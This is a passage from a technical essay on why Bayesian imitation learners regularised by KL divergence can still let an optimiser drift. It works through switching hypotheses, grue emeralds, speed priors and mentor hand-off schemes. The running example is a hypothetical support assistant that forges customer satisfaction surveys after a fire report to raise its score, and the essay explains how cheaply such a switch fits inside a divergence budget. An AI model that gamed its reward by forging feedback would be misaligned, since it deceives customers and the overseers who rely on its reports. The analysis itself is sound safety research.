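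The constant d is also hard to pin down because it depends on the programming language. For a fixed behaviour like the forged survey, d could be a few bits in a language with a built-in instruction for switching between programs, or thousands in an awkward language. Here a shift of 1,000 bits between languages can add as much as 693 nats to the penalty, though a fixed shift hardly matters when the lengths grow without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a penalty so large that no optimiser would ever accept it.

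There are some reasons to think the real price is lower than a count of characters suggests.

A program that predicts a support worker well must already detect what customers are writing about, and it probably contains some representation of surveys too. A switching version of that program could reuse those parts, so the extra length would be only the code needed to point to them and join them together. That could be far less than K(E) + K(φ). The proof does not use this saving, because it applies one value of Δ to every program, including programs that have no representation of a fire. The size of the saving is hard to estimate, since no one knows what the shortest good program for predicting a person looks like, or whether it has parts that another program could easily reuse.

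A fixed penalty also matters less the longer the system runs. The penalty for the 500-bit switch is 347 nats. With the penalty coefficient β of 0.05 that Lambert found in an open-source library, that is equivalent to a total of 17.3 points of survey score. If forging the survey raises the average score by 0.3 points per chat, the gain exceeds the penalty after 58 chats, which takes less than a day for an assistant that handles 500 chats a day.

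This calculation assumes that all the chats belong to one continuous history. If the history restarts with each customer, it no longer contains the earlier forged surveys, and the optimiser would again incur a penalty of up to 17.3 points for a gain of 0.3. A penalty in the hundreds of nats could therefore protect a chatbot that answers one customer at a time, but not an agent that works for months with a continuous memory. A hard limit for the whole history would not have this weakness, provided that engineers did not raise it in proportion to the history's length. A limit of 0.1 nats per chat, for example, would allow the 500-bit switch after about 3,500 chats.

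Cohen and colleagues answer the objection partly with an experiment. They limited an optimiser to a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats from a real language model, and it found a simple behaviour that fitted within these limits, as a later section describes. This suggests that some non-human behaviour requires little divergence in practice, whatever d may be for a universal prior. The experiment does not measure how much divergence is needed to pursue an arbitrary score nearly optimally. They acknowledge that current systems were too weak to show precisely the failure that the theorem describes.

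### What a later version of the argument pins down

One of the unknown terms, K(E), has a fairly low upper bound. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a similar argument about switches for the opposite purpose, to make an agent cautious. Their agent predicts its environment rather than a human, and the switch is from ordinary rewards to a terrible reward of −L forever. Once something new has happened, the agent cannot rule out such a switch. If this possibility lowers its expected reward enough, it hands control to a *mentor*, a trusted human or policy.

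Ebtekar and Cohen measure how new a moment is by its *stopping complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and stops at exactly that moment. If an event E, such as a fire report, has just happened for the first time, a program can wait for E and then stop, so the stopping complexity is at most K(E) plus a constant. The event can also be one that has happened before. To stop at the hundredth fire report, the program also needs the number 100, which adds about 12 bits.

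A program can always specify the event by counting. If the history is a million bits long, the program can read a million bits and stop. With the code for whole numbers that we used above, this takes about 29 bits plus a constant, and for a history of a trillion bits it takes about 50. So the event never has to contribute more than a few dozen bits plus a constant to Δ, even if nothing of interest has just happened. At a million bits, it adds at most about 20 nats, again leaving aside the constant. Describing φ takes additional bits.

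Ebtekar and Cohen also replace the shortest program with a sum over all of them. Their *stopping probability* is the chance that a program written by tossing coins stops at exactly the present moment. The agent's credence that a switch happens now is at least 2^-|i| times the stopping probability, where |i| is the length of a fixed set of instructions for running a model of the environment and a stopping program side by side. This bound includes the many different descriptions of the same moment, which the original bound leaves out.

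A given program stops at most once on any one history, so its stopping probabilities across all moments add up to less than one. Fewer than 100 moments can therefore have a stopping probability of 1% or more, even in a history that never ends. The guaranteed credence in a switch is usually small as a result, but an optimiser that can wait for a good moment needs only one.

The length of the fixed instructions is still unknown, which is a problem for anyone designing a safeguard. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent will never bring about an event E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant they do not calculate. For an event with K(E) = 15 bits, L has to be about 34 million if C is 10, and about 4 × 10^34 if C is 100. Choosing an enormous L makes the agent more cautious, and the proven limit on how often it has to hand over control for safety grows in proportion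 to L. Ebtekar and Cohen expect that it will take experiments to find out whether any setting is both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks.

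## Why does more human data not remove it?

The lower limit on the credence in φ seems to contradict Solomonoff's classic 1978 result about Bayesian prediction. If the support worker's true policy is among the imitator's hypotheses, the imitator's predictions converge to that policy as the record grows. After a billion chats without a forged survey, we might expect the imitator to have learned that the worker does not forge surveys.

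Both results are correct. The convergence result guarantees that the imitator gives high probability to the worker's actions, but it puts a much weaker limit on the probability the imitator gives to actions the worker never takes, especially at any one moment.

### Convergence to the human

Let μ be the worker's true policy and w(μ) its prior weight. As we saw, the mixture is never smaller than any one of the terms it adds up, so for any history h

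ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) μ(h).

(Here μ(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities of the worker's replies, given the customers' messages.) Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives

ln( μ(h) / ξ(h) ) ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) ).

This is true of every history, so it is also true on average over the histories that the worker's own choices produce. That average is the KL divergence of the worker from the imitator, added up over all the replies. Therefore

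KL(μ‖ξ) ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) ).

The right-hand side does not depend on the length of the history. With a prior weight of 2^-1000, the total divergence is at most 693 nats over all time. If the company records 500 chats a day for ten years, the average divergence is below 0.0004 nats per chat. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses the same total to bound other measures of error, such as the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities.

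Under the universal prior, the limit in nats is 0.693 times the description length, in bits, of the worker's policy. According to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), no other prior with a short program can improve on this by more than a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that when the sequence involves no chance, the number of wrong guesses is at most about 1.4 for each bit of the program that generates it.

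These totals are less useful for a real person. If the worker's policy takes a billion bits to describe, the limit is 693 million nats, and the company may never have enough chats for that limit to be informative. But an imitator can learn far faster than the general bound guarantees. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* describes a predictor that sees the same million-bit picture repeatedly. The general bound allows up to a million errors, although the predictor should know what to expect after seeing the picture a couple of times.

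*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a bound that depends on the data h seen so far. The expected future error is at most ln(1/w(μ|h)), where w(μ|h) is the true policy's posterior weight. Once that weight reaches 0.999, the worker's total future divergence from the imitator is at most about 0.001 nats. Convergence also doesn't require the exact mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a trained model's total squared error is finite too, if the ideal mixture's divergence from the model is finite.

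The universal prior can make an imitator confident of a general rule, which Laplace's rule cannot do. Suppose there will be a million late requests, and the worker has refused the first thousand. Laplace's rule gives a probability of only 0.1% that the worker will refuse all the others. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the same calculation for a thousand black ravens in a population of a million. The universal prior gives "always refuse" substantial weight because it has a short program. If the worker keeps refusing, the posterior weight of "always refuse" approaches one.

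### Where the guarantee stops

The inequality ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) μ(h) prevents the imitator from ruling out what the worker does. For an action the worker never takes, μ is zero, so the inequality only requires ξ to be at least zero.

The imitator does lose some accuracy by giving credence to such an action, because it has less left for the replies the worker sends. If the credence is c, the loss is −ln(1 − c), which is about c when c is small and far below the optimiser's penalty of ln(1/c). In nats:

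| Credence in an action the worker never takes | Worker's divergence from the imitator | Optimiser's divergence from the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

Reducing the credence from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in a million would double the optimiser's penalty but improve the imitator's accuracy by less than a thousandth of a nat.

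The convergence bound limits the sum of the credences in things the worker never does. The loss −ln(1 − c) is at least c, so this sum, taken over all the worker's chats, is at most ln(1/w(μ)) on average. The credences must therefore become very small in most chats, but not necessarily in every chat.

For example, suppose the data have eliminated every hypothesis except two. One is the true policy μ, which started with a weight of 2^-1000. The other, μ′, matches μ until the first fire report and then forges surveys. If Δ is 10 bits, μ′ started with a weight of 2^-1010. Both have given the same probability to every reply so far, so μ′ still has 1/1,024 of the weight of μ, whether the record holds a thousand chats or a billion.

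Since the weights add up to one, the true policy now has a weight of 1,024/1,025 and the switching version has 1/1,025. The data have multiplied the switching version's weight by about 2^1000, because that version predicted the worker's actions as well as the true policy did.

The 2013 bound now limits the expected error over the worker's whole future to ln(1,025/1,024), or about 0.00098 nats. If a customer reports a fire and the worker replies, the imitator's expected error equals this limit. If an optimiser forges the survey instead, its penalty is 6.93 nats. The imitator has converged almost perfectly to the worker, but the forgery still fits within a budget of 10 nats.

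The small example of this asymmetry in the first section is Proposition 1 in the paper by Cohen and colleagues. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances means that two towns close to a third must be fairly close to each other. In the proof, the demonstrator is a coin that never lands heads, and the base policy is a coin that lands heads with probability ε/2, where ε is any small number. The new policy is identical to the base policy. If ε is 0.01, the demonstrator's divergence from the base policy is 0.005 nats and the new policy's is zero. But the new policy's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, because the new policy sometimes lands heads and the demonstrator never does.

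I don't find the coin very alarming by itself. The new coin lands heads once in 200 tosses, as often as the base coin, so anyone who accepts the imitator should accept the new policy too. The greater danger is that an optimiser can make a rare action common, as in Theorem 1.

The convergence bound also assumes that the worker is choosing the replies. The derivation holds for any customer messages, but it averages over replies drawn from the worker's policy. Once an optimiser takes over, the history can contain replies that the worker would never have sent. In the example, the true policy gave forgery a probability of zero, so a single forged survey after the fire reduces its posterior weight to zero. The bound on the remaining error, ln(1/w(μ|h)), is then infinite, and the imitator's predictions come only from policies that gave the forgery some probability.

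The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* avoids this problem by updating its weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. With that rule, μ′ would keep its weight of 1/1,025, and the optimiser's penalty would be 6.9 nats for each forged survey instead of 6.9 nats in total. A budget of 20 nats would then let the optimiser forge two surveys with certainty, rather than any number, though for some actions even two would be far too many. The rule also requires a reliable record of who wrote each reply.

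### Grue emeralds

Philosophers have argued about hypotheses like μ′ for decades, usually with an example that Nelson Goodman made famous in 1955 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nelson Goodman*). A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. They disagree about the first emerald examined after t, but examining more emeralds before t does not help us decide between them.

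The grue hypothesis is more complicated in our language because it mentions a time, but this depends on which words are basic. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before t and otherwise green. In a language where "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, the definition of "green" has to mention a time. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, points out that the grue hypothesis is then the simpler one.

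For the universal prior, this is a question about which programming language to use. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends something like assembly language, the low-level code that controls a processor directly. Inventing a word for "grue" doesn't shorten a program in such a language, because the program still has to contain the word's full definition. Hutter thinks that formally defining which languages are natural is the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

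Suppose the simplicity reply succeeds, and the grue hypothesis turns out to be 20 bits longer than its rival. It then has about a millionth of its rival's weight, so a jeweller predicting the colour of the next emerald can ignore it. But for an optimiser, a credence of one in a million means a penalty of only 13.8 nats. If the optimiser profits from blue emeralds and has a budget of 20 nats, simplicity would have to count far more heavily against the grue hypothesis to make it useless.

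Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have used more often to make predictions. People have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so the green hypothesis *overrides* the grue hypothesis, and we don't project the grue hypothesis into the future at all. An imitator that worked this way could give switching hypotheses a weight of zero, but then it couldn't learn from a worker who really did switch.

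### The next simple event

A jeweller can find out whether emeralds are grue by waiting until t. In the same way, if a customer reports a fire while the worker is still answering, the worker's reply is evidence against the hypothesis of a switch to forgery after a fire report. If φ gives that reply a probability of 10% and the true policy gives it nearly 100%, each such report cuts the switching hypothesis to about a tenth of its previous weight.

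More human data does help. Each time something new happens while the worker is in charge, the hypotheses that predicted a switch at that point lose weight, and the optimiser has to find a more complicated event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with the simplest one of your second month of life.

The gain is slow, however. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length, while each bit adds at most 0.69 nats to the penalty. Suppose the company could show its worker new kinds of event in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. To raise the penalty by 10 nats, it might need about 22,000 times as many kinds. (One chat can contain many new events, so this need not mean 22,000 times as many chats.)

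In the long run, the gain is slower still. Proposition 2 shows that as the history gets longer, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, it is eventually less than the logarithm of the history's length, and less than the logarithm of that logarithm.

The proof uses events of the form "T steps have passed". Such an event happens exactly once in any environment, and describing it takes as many bits as describing the number T, plus a constant. The question is then how simple a number we can find beyond the present step. Powers of two are easy to describe, because we only have to give the exponent. With the same code for whole numbers as in the previous section, and leaving out constants:

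| Steps so far (about) | A number still to come | Bits to describe it | Bits for a typical number of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2^20 | 8.5 | 28.6 |
| 1 billion | 2^30 | 9.5 | 39.8 |
| 1 trillion | 2^40 | 10.1 | 50.6 |
| 10^30 | 2^100 | 12.1 | 113.3 |

From the first row to the last, the history becomes 10^24 times as long, but the description of the round number grows by less than 4 bits, which would raise the optimiser's penalty by about 2.5 nats.

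Some short programs print very large numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any program of at most n bits can print, and let f be any computable function. A program can print f(n) + 1 if it contains n and the instructions for f. That takes roughly log₂ n bits, plus smaller terms and a constant, which is less than n bits when n is large. So B eventually exceeds every computable function. As long as the history is shorter than B(n), the number B(n) is still to come, and it has a description of at most n bits. As the history gets longer, the description length of the simplest number still to come therefore grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues take this fact from a 1970 paper by Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin.

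Hutter had earlier described how round numbers affect prediction. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* considers a predictor that has seen n ones in a row, such as n days on which the sun rose. Its credence that the next symbol will be a zero is about 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs n. On day 2^20, after some 2,900 years of sunrises, its credence that the sun will not rise could be about a million times higher than on a typical day in the same century. People have also expected trouble on round dates, such as software failures on 1 January 2000. The credences for all the days add up to a finite total, as the convergence bound requires. In his 2009 list of open problems, Hutter notes that the probability of a wrong prediction shrinks more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum.

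Even so, these credences do tend to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states a strong form of convergence called *strong merging*, in which the predictor's probabilities for all future events, however distant, approach the true ones. Proposition 2 is compatible with this because the credence in a switch at the simplest future step still tends to zero, but more slowly than any computable function that does.

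Proposition 2 also doesn't limit how long an optimiser has to wait. If each chat is one step and the company has had a million chats, then at about 500 chats a day it will reach 2^20 in about 97 days, but the next power of two comes more than five years later. Waiting isn't very important at this scale, though. Any step in a history of a million steps takes about 29 bits to specify by counting, so waiting for a power of two saves about 20 bits, or 14 nats. That could matter for a budget of 20 nats, but it matters little if the other terms in Δ come to thousands of bits.

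### Dates and restarts

These events are only dates, and it is hard to worry about an assistant that might start forging surveys at its trillionth step. A system that restarts with each customer will never reach that step, and one that ignores the date could not react to it.

This objection has some force. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* observes that we often don't know when a sequence began, and that averaging over the possible starting points smooths out the spikes at round numbers. If an imitator assigns equal probability to a thousand starting points, a switch at exactly step 2^20 gets about a thousandth of the credence it would otherwise have, which adds 6.9 nats to the penalty.

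The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Random Emeralds*, goes further in the case of grue. Suppose someone draws emeralds at random, and their colours are independent of when anyone examines them. Then every ordering of the same colours should have the same prior probability. "All emeralds are grue" allows only one ordering, with the green emeralds first and the blue ones after. Its prior probability is therefore at most one divided by the number of possible orderings. For 5 green emeralds followed by 5 blue ones, this is 1 in 252, and for 5 green followed by 45 blue, it is 1 in 2,118,760. For 1,000 green followed by 1,000 blue, it is below 10^-600, which would mean a penalty of over 1,380 nats.

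An imitator with this kind of prior would be well protected against switches at particular dates. But a support worker's replies are not random draws, because the worker gains experience, gets tired and receives new instructions. An imitator that ignored the order of events would miss these changes. Neth presents the argument as applying to the best case for inductive reasoning, and gives a counterexample in which green emeralds lie nearer the surface, so miners find them first. The argument is also about different orderings of otherwise similar cases. A fire report differs from the earlier chats in its content, so the cap doesn't apply to a hypothesis about fires.

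Restarting the system doesn't rule out hypotheses that depend on what a chat contains. If each chat is a separate history, the hypothesis to worry about is "forge the survey in any chat that contains a fire report". When no chat on record contains a fire report, this hypothesis fits the record perfectly, no matter how often the system restarts. Customers also mention dates, order numbers and the names of new routers, so even a system with no clock may see a chat unlike any on record, such as the first to mention the year 2030.

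Restarting makes the optimiser incur the penalty again in each chat, but some tasks don't allow restarts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* contrasts a driving system that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. Its other example is a sales representative who emails potential clients, because a relationship with a client can't be restarted. Cohen and colleagues assume a single unbroken history that the imitator can always see in full.

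Cohen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical analogue of Proposition 2. They write that developers are finding that unprecedented road conditions occur all the time, even with enormous datasets. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible, and it concerns new road conditions rather than new dates. For example, a lorry carrying a load of traffic lights is easy to describe and could be missing from a very large dataset.

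The example is better evidence that new events keep occurring than that simple new ones do. Many new road conditions may be odd combinations of weather, traffic and roadworks that take hundreds of bits to specify. The proof of Proposition 2 guarantees short descriptions only for step counts. For the kinds of events engineers worry about, we would have to find out how complicated the new ones are and how quickly the simple ones run out.

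### Staged refusals

If a switching hypothesis loses weight only when its event occurs, the company could cause that event. It could send the worker a fake fire report, or offer money for a forged survey, and add the worker's refusals to the record.

This should work better than collecting more ordinary chats. A hypothesis's predictions depend only on the history, so an invented fire report that reads exactly like a real one has the same effect. A single example eliminates every hypothesis that was certain of a forgery at that point. The engineers can also begin with the simplest events, where the optimiser's penalty would be lowest. If the worker refuses in many different odd situations, that is evidence against any hypothesis in which the worker is generally dishonest.

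But a refusal after a fire report has no effect on a hypothesis that switches after a flood. It has no effect on one that switches after the *second* fire report either, which takes only a few more bits to describe. Suppose the company stages 1,000 fire reports and the worker responds properly to all of them. A hypothesis that switches at the 1,001st has to specify that number, which takes about 17 bits and adds at most 11.5 nats to the optimiser's penalty. If the optimiser can wait for the 1,024th report, the number takes about 7 bits and adds at most 4.7 nats. (Both figures leave out a constant.)

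A written statement from the worker, such as "I would never fill in a customer's survey", would not help much. The imitator reweights each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the worker's actions, and writing this sentence is one of those actions. A switching hypothesis that copies the worker until a fire report predicts the sentence exactly as well as the true policy. The statement can lower the weight of hypotheses about openly dishonest workers, who would be less likely to write it.

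Some events are also hard to stage. The engineers have to think of them first, and they can't easily produce a ten-year history or give the worker control of a power station. The worker must be the one answering when the event first occurs. If the optimiser is in charge then, its own reply goes into the history, and a forged survey adds weight to the hypothesis the company wanted to refute.

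## Which actions receive the probability?

When a customer reports the first fire, an imitator with the universal prior must divide its probability among all the replies the worker might send. Most of it usually goes to replies that continue the worker's habits. The rest goes mostly to behaviours that a short program can produce, such as sending nothing.

### Habits that continue

A worker who has answered 100,000 chats in polite English will probably answer a fire report in polite English too. The universal prior leads to the same prediction, because a program for "always polite" is shorter than one for "polite until there is a fire".

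*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives an upper limit on the posterior weight of more complicated programs. Among programs that reproduce the record exactly, those at least k bits longer than the shortest have a combined weight of at most C × 2^-k, where C depends on the programming language. If C were 1, programs at least 10 bits longer than the shortest would together have less than a thousandth of the weight.

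The imitator may continue a habit where the worker would break it. Suppose the worker has begun every chat by asking for the order number. "Always ask for the order number first" is shorter than the same rule with an exception for fires, so the imitator may put most of its probability on asking a customer with a burning router for an order number. If the worker had instead sometimes skipped the question when a customer was upset, a program that explains this by the worker's concern for customers might be shorter than one that lists the exceptions. That program would probably predict an exception for fires as well.

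### Short descriptions

The remaining probability goes to programs that do something quite different after the fire. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so Cohen and colleagues argue that an open-minded Bayesian imitator should rule out simple behaviours in new situations less readily than complex ones.

A rough ranking can use an imaginary programming language with 256 instructions, so each takes 8 bits. Common operations, such as sending nothing or finding the last message, are single instructions. Naming one of the 32,000 tokens in the language's vocabulary takes about 15 bits. The lengths in the table are illustrative and leave out the test for a fire report and the code that joins the parts, both of which every row needs.

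| Behaviour after the fire report | What the program contains | Extra bits | Contribution to the penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send nothing | 1 instruction | 8 | 5.5 |
| Repeat the previous reply | 2 instructions | 16 | 11.1 |
| Copy the customer's message | 2 instructions | 16 | 11.1 |
| Send the same arbitrary word every time | 1 instruction, 1 token | 23 | 15.9 |
| Always take the first option on a list | 3 instructions | 24 | 16.6 |
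| Send 200 tokens drawn at random | 4 instructions | 32 | 22.2 |
| Seek the highest total survey score | 5 instructions, 1 target value | 79 | 54.8 |
| Send one particular random text of 200 tokens | 1 instruction, 200 tokens | 3,001 | 2,080 |

(The target value takes 39 bits, as in the earlier example of a long history.)

There are 32,000^200 texts of 200 tokens, or about 10^901. Specifying one drawn at random almost certainly takes about 2,990 bits. Random text in general is simple to describe, however, because a hypothesis may involve chance and a short program can draw tokens at random. An optimiser would therefore need about 22 nats to send gibberish of any kind, but about 2,080 nats to send one particular piece of it, such as a very long password.

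The table leaves out many behaviours that have short programs because they reuse the program for predicting the worker. For example, answering each customer as the worker would have answered the previous one may add only a few instructions to that program, although no support worker would do it.

A behaviour can be cheap without being any use to an optimiser. Silence has the lowest penalty in the table, but customers who get no answer are unlikely to give high scores. The optimiser needs something that has both a short description and a high score. Cohen and colleagues argue that pursuing the score directly can meet both conditions, since a program needs very little code to add up rewards. (Whether competent planning is really simple is a harder question, which the next section takes up.)

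### Choosing a programming language

Silence takes one instruction in our imaginary language, but in another language it might take 50 bits, while copying the customer might take 10. The *invariance theorem* limits such differences to a constant number of bits, c, which is roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives LISP and Python as an example, and says the constant may be large but doesn't matter for long enough strings.

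Silence is not a long string, though.

According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a hypothesis's prior weight can differ by a factor of up to 4^c between two languages. One factor of 2^c comes from the change in the hypothesis's length, and the other from rescaling all the weights to add up to one. The combined factor is about a million (13.9 nats) if c is only 10, and about 10^60 (139 nats) if c is 100, and either would be enough to reorder the top of the table.

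Putting the random text ahead of silence takes many more bits. The gap is 2,993 bits, and the two translators, one in each direction, would have to total at least that length to close it. Translators between real programming languages can easily be that long, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that silence stays ahead of the random text.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that how much description lengths differ between two languages depends on whether we choose the languages or the sequence first. If we fix the languages and consider longer and longer sequences, the average description length per symbol becomes the same in both. But if we fix the sequence first, we can choose languages that make its two description lengths differ by as much as we like. For instance, someone who already had a random text could design a language with a single instruction for sending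 it.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much harm a bad choice of prior can do. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to predict its environment and then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a high probability to the agent receiving zero reward forever if it ever departs from that policy. The agent then follows the policy as long as it expects a reward above some small threshold, so it never tests the prediction and never learns that it is false.

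These results are about an agent, whereas an imitator is a predictor. For pure prediction, a change of language only adds a constant to the bound on total error. But before the first fire, the imitator has no more evidence about how the worker would reply to a fire report than AIXI has about the actions it never tries.

We can use one of Leike and Hutter's lemmas to build a bad prior for the router company. Let ξ be the ordinary imitator, and let ρ be a hypothesis that matches ξ until the first fire report and then always sends one fixed random text. The new imitator is

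ξ′ = 0.001 ξ + 0.999 ρ.

By the lemma, this is also a universal mixture, in which every computable hypothesis has a positive weight. Until the fire, ξ and ρ make the same predictions, so the data don't change their relative weights. After the fire, the new imitator gives the random text a probability of at least 99.9%. Yet the bound on the worker's total divergence from the imitator has risen by only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. So even the claim that most of the probability goes to the worker's habits depends on the choice of prior.

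Nobody would choose this prior on purpose, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes it and others like it. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators to and from some reference language. This requirement would exclude a language built around our random text, because one of the translators would have to contain the text. It might not exclude a language built around silence. In their construction, one translator contains the favoured policy, which can be very short, and the other needs only 10 bits if the reward threshold is 0.001. They point out that someone still has to choose the reference language.

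Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a language by weighting languages according to how easily they can simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that the weights he sought do not exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over all universal machines, which still requires someone to choose the machines' weights, and finds that this produces the same class of priors as choosing a single machine.

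Sterkenburg also doubts that a preference for short programs explains why universal predictors work. These predictors converge because, for each computable hypothesis, the mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Our bad prior has that property too. An imitator's success in ordinary chats is therefore weak evidence about how it ranks silence, copying and gibberish after a fire.

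### Counting running time

The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs. A short program that tries every possible reply before choosing one has the same weight as an equally short program that finishes at once. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, set out in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, also depends on running time. Its guiding rule is that the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

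One way to sample from this prior is to toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, the program may run for 2^i steps. Further tosses supply the program's bits, and each bit the program reads halves its remaining time. An output that takes twice as long to compute is therefore about half as likely.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant in which a program of length n bits that takes t steps has a weight of

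2^-n / t.

Each doubling of the running time then has the same effect as one more bit of length. They also show that Schmidhuber's original is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to 2^-2n / t, where one more bit of length has the same effect as two doublings of the running time.

A program that searches all 200-token replies for the one with the highest expected survey score may have short code, but it has to try about 2^2,993 replies. Under Filan and colleagues' prior, the search lowers the program's weight by nearly 3,000 bits, about as much as if its code had contained a random text of 200 tokens. Silence takes almost no time to compute, so a program that outputs it keeps its weight.

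A speed prior strongly penalizes exhaustive planning, but not necessarily planning with good shortcuts. Suppose the program tries only a million replies, and evaluating each takes no longer than all its calculations up to the fire. Its total running time is then at most about a million times as long, which lowers its weight by no more than 20 bits. The reduction may be much smaller if predicting the worker has already taken a lot of computation.

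Hypotheses that switch behaviour partway through also keep some probability. Filan and colleagues use one in a proof about how quickly a computer can approximate Schmidhuber's prior. Their program runs another program until it has printed n symbols, then stops it and prints a chosen symbol instead. This requires adding only a timer and a code for n, which takes 2 log₂ n bits in their proof. For a million symbols, the code takes about 40 bits, which adds at most 28 nats to an optimiser's penalty under their prior and at most 55 under Schmidhuber's, excluding the timer and the constants.

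An imitator with a speed prior has weaker guarantees about ordinary human behaviour. Under the universal prior, the bound on the worker's total divergence from the imitator stays fixed however long the record becomes. Filan and colleagues' bound for a speed prior grows with the logarithm of the record's length and covers only policies that a computer can estimate reasonably quickly. Their prior is computable, but the known method for computing it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so it is no more practical for a support assistant than the universal prior.

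*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* mentions a simpler restriction, considering only policies whose running time grows at most linearly with the length of the history. Taken literally, this would still allow the search through all 200-token replies, because the number of such replies, though enormous, doesn't grow with the history.

### Returning to a default

A Gaussian process is a broad prior that has nothing to do with program length. It is a probability distribution over functions, usually one that makes similar outputs likely for similar inputs. Engineers choose a *prior mean*, which is the value the model predicts when it has no relevant data, and a *length scale* ℓ, which determines how far the influence of an observation reaches. In a common version, a single exact observation at distance d moves the prediction from the prior mean towards the observed value by a fraction

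exp(−d² / 2ℓ²).

This is 61% at one length scale, 14% at two and 1% at three. Far from all the data, the model returns to its prior mean.

Suppose an imitator scores each of five kinds of reply with an independent Gaussian process, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the five processes are identical and the fire report is far from every recorded chat, each kind of reply gets a probability of about 1/5. The worker's habits don't carry over, and silence gets no extra probability for being simple. If one of the five kinds is a forged survey, a policy that always chooses it incurs a penalty of only about 1.6 nats. An imitator with no preference for simplicity can therefore be a worse base policy than one with the universal prior.

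The engineers could instead give "pass to a manager" a much higher prior mean than the other replies. That would be a sensible default for a fire, provided the model treats the report as unfamiliar. If it measures the distance between messages by shared words, "my router is on fire" will be very close to "my router is on order", and the model will answer as if the customer were asking about a delivery.

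### Which conclusions need a preference for simplicity?

The prior alone determines the relative weights of hypotheses that have agreed about everything on record, whether that prior favours short programs, long ones or programs that mention routers.

Every imitator must also give almost no probability to most random texts. The credences of all 200-token texts add up to at most one, so at most a million of the 10^901 texts can have a credence of one in a million or higher. If we fix the imitator first and then draw a text at random, the chance that the text has a credence of 2^-1,000 or higher is at most 2^-1,993. The bad prior could give the text more credence than this only because we chose the text before the prior.

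With infinitely many hypotheses, some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Only finitely many hypotheses have descriptions below any given length, and only finitely many can have weights above any given positive number, so all hypotheses beyond some length must have small weights. But a designer can still give any particular complicated hypothesis more weight than a simpler one.

The ranking in the table requires a prior that favours short programs in a language not built around unusual behaviours. A lower bound like 2^-Δ requires only that switching hypotheses have enough weight. Under speed priors, silence and copying still rank far above a particular random text, but exhaustive search drops to around the same level as that text. For a Gaussian process, the engineers' defaults determine the ranking far from the data.

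## Does it reach superhuman planning or deliberate deception?

An assistant that falls silent after a fire report doesn't help the customer, but its silence doesn't suggest that it would try to seize power. AI safety researchers have asked whether an imitator might also give some probability to planning far better than any human can. Some of its hypotheses might contain agents with their own goals, which predict the human correctly until a false prediction would serve those goals.

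### Planning without human limits

David Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that because people plan, a flexible model that prefers simple explanations should learn to imitate them by learning something like their planning process. It probably won't learn exactly the right process, and a slightly wrong one could be dangerous. For example, a person may plan only a certain number of steps ahead, and the model may learn the same kind of planning without the limit. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, because the errors might be harmless or engineers might restrict the model so that it cannot plan.

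In a later online discussion, Krueger explained that the danger was superhuman planning, which is simpler than human planning under most reasonable priors. Michael Cohen replied that a Bayesian imitator would almost immediately reject the hypothesis that the people it imitates are superhuman planners. He argued that, for most goals, a superb planner would take over the world or do something similarly drastic, and the people in the imitator's data have not.

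Suppose one hypothesis says that the support worker plans brilliantly to get high survey scores, and its program is 1,000 bits shorter than that of an ordinary hypothesis about the worker, so it starts with 2^1000 times the weight. If it gives each recorded reply half the probability that the ordinary hypothesis does, it loses that advantage after 1,000 replies, or about two days of chats. A complete description of a person might be a billion bits longer than the planner hypothesis, but the imitator also gives weight to incomplete descriptions. A rough program that copies the worker's most common replies would soon outweigh the planner hypothesis.

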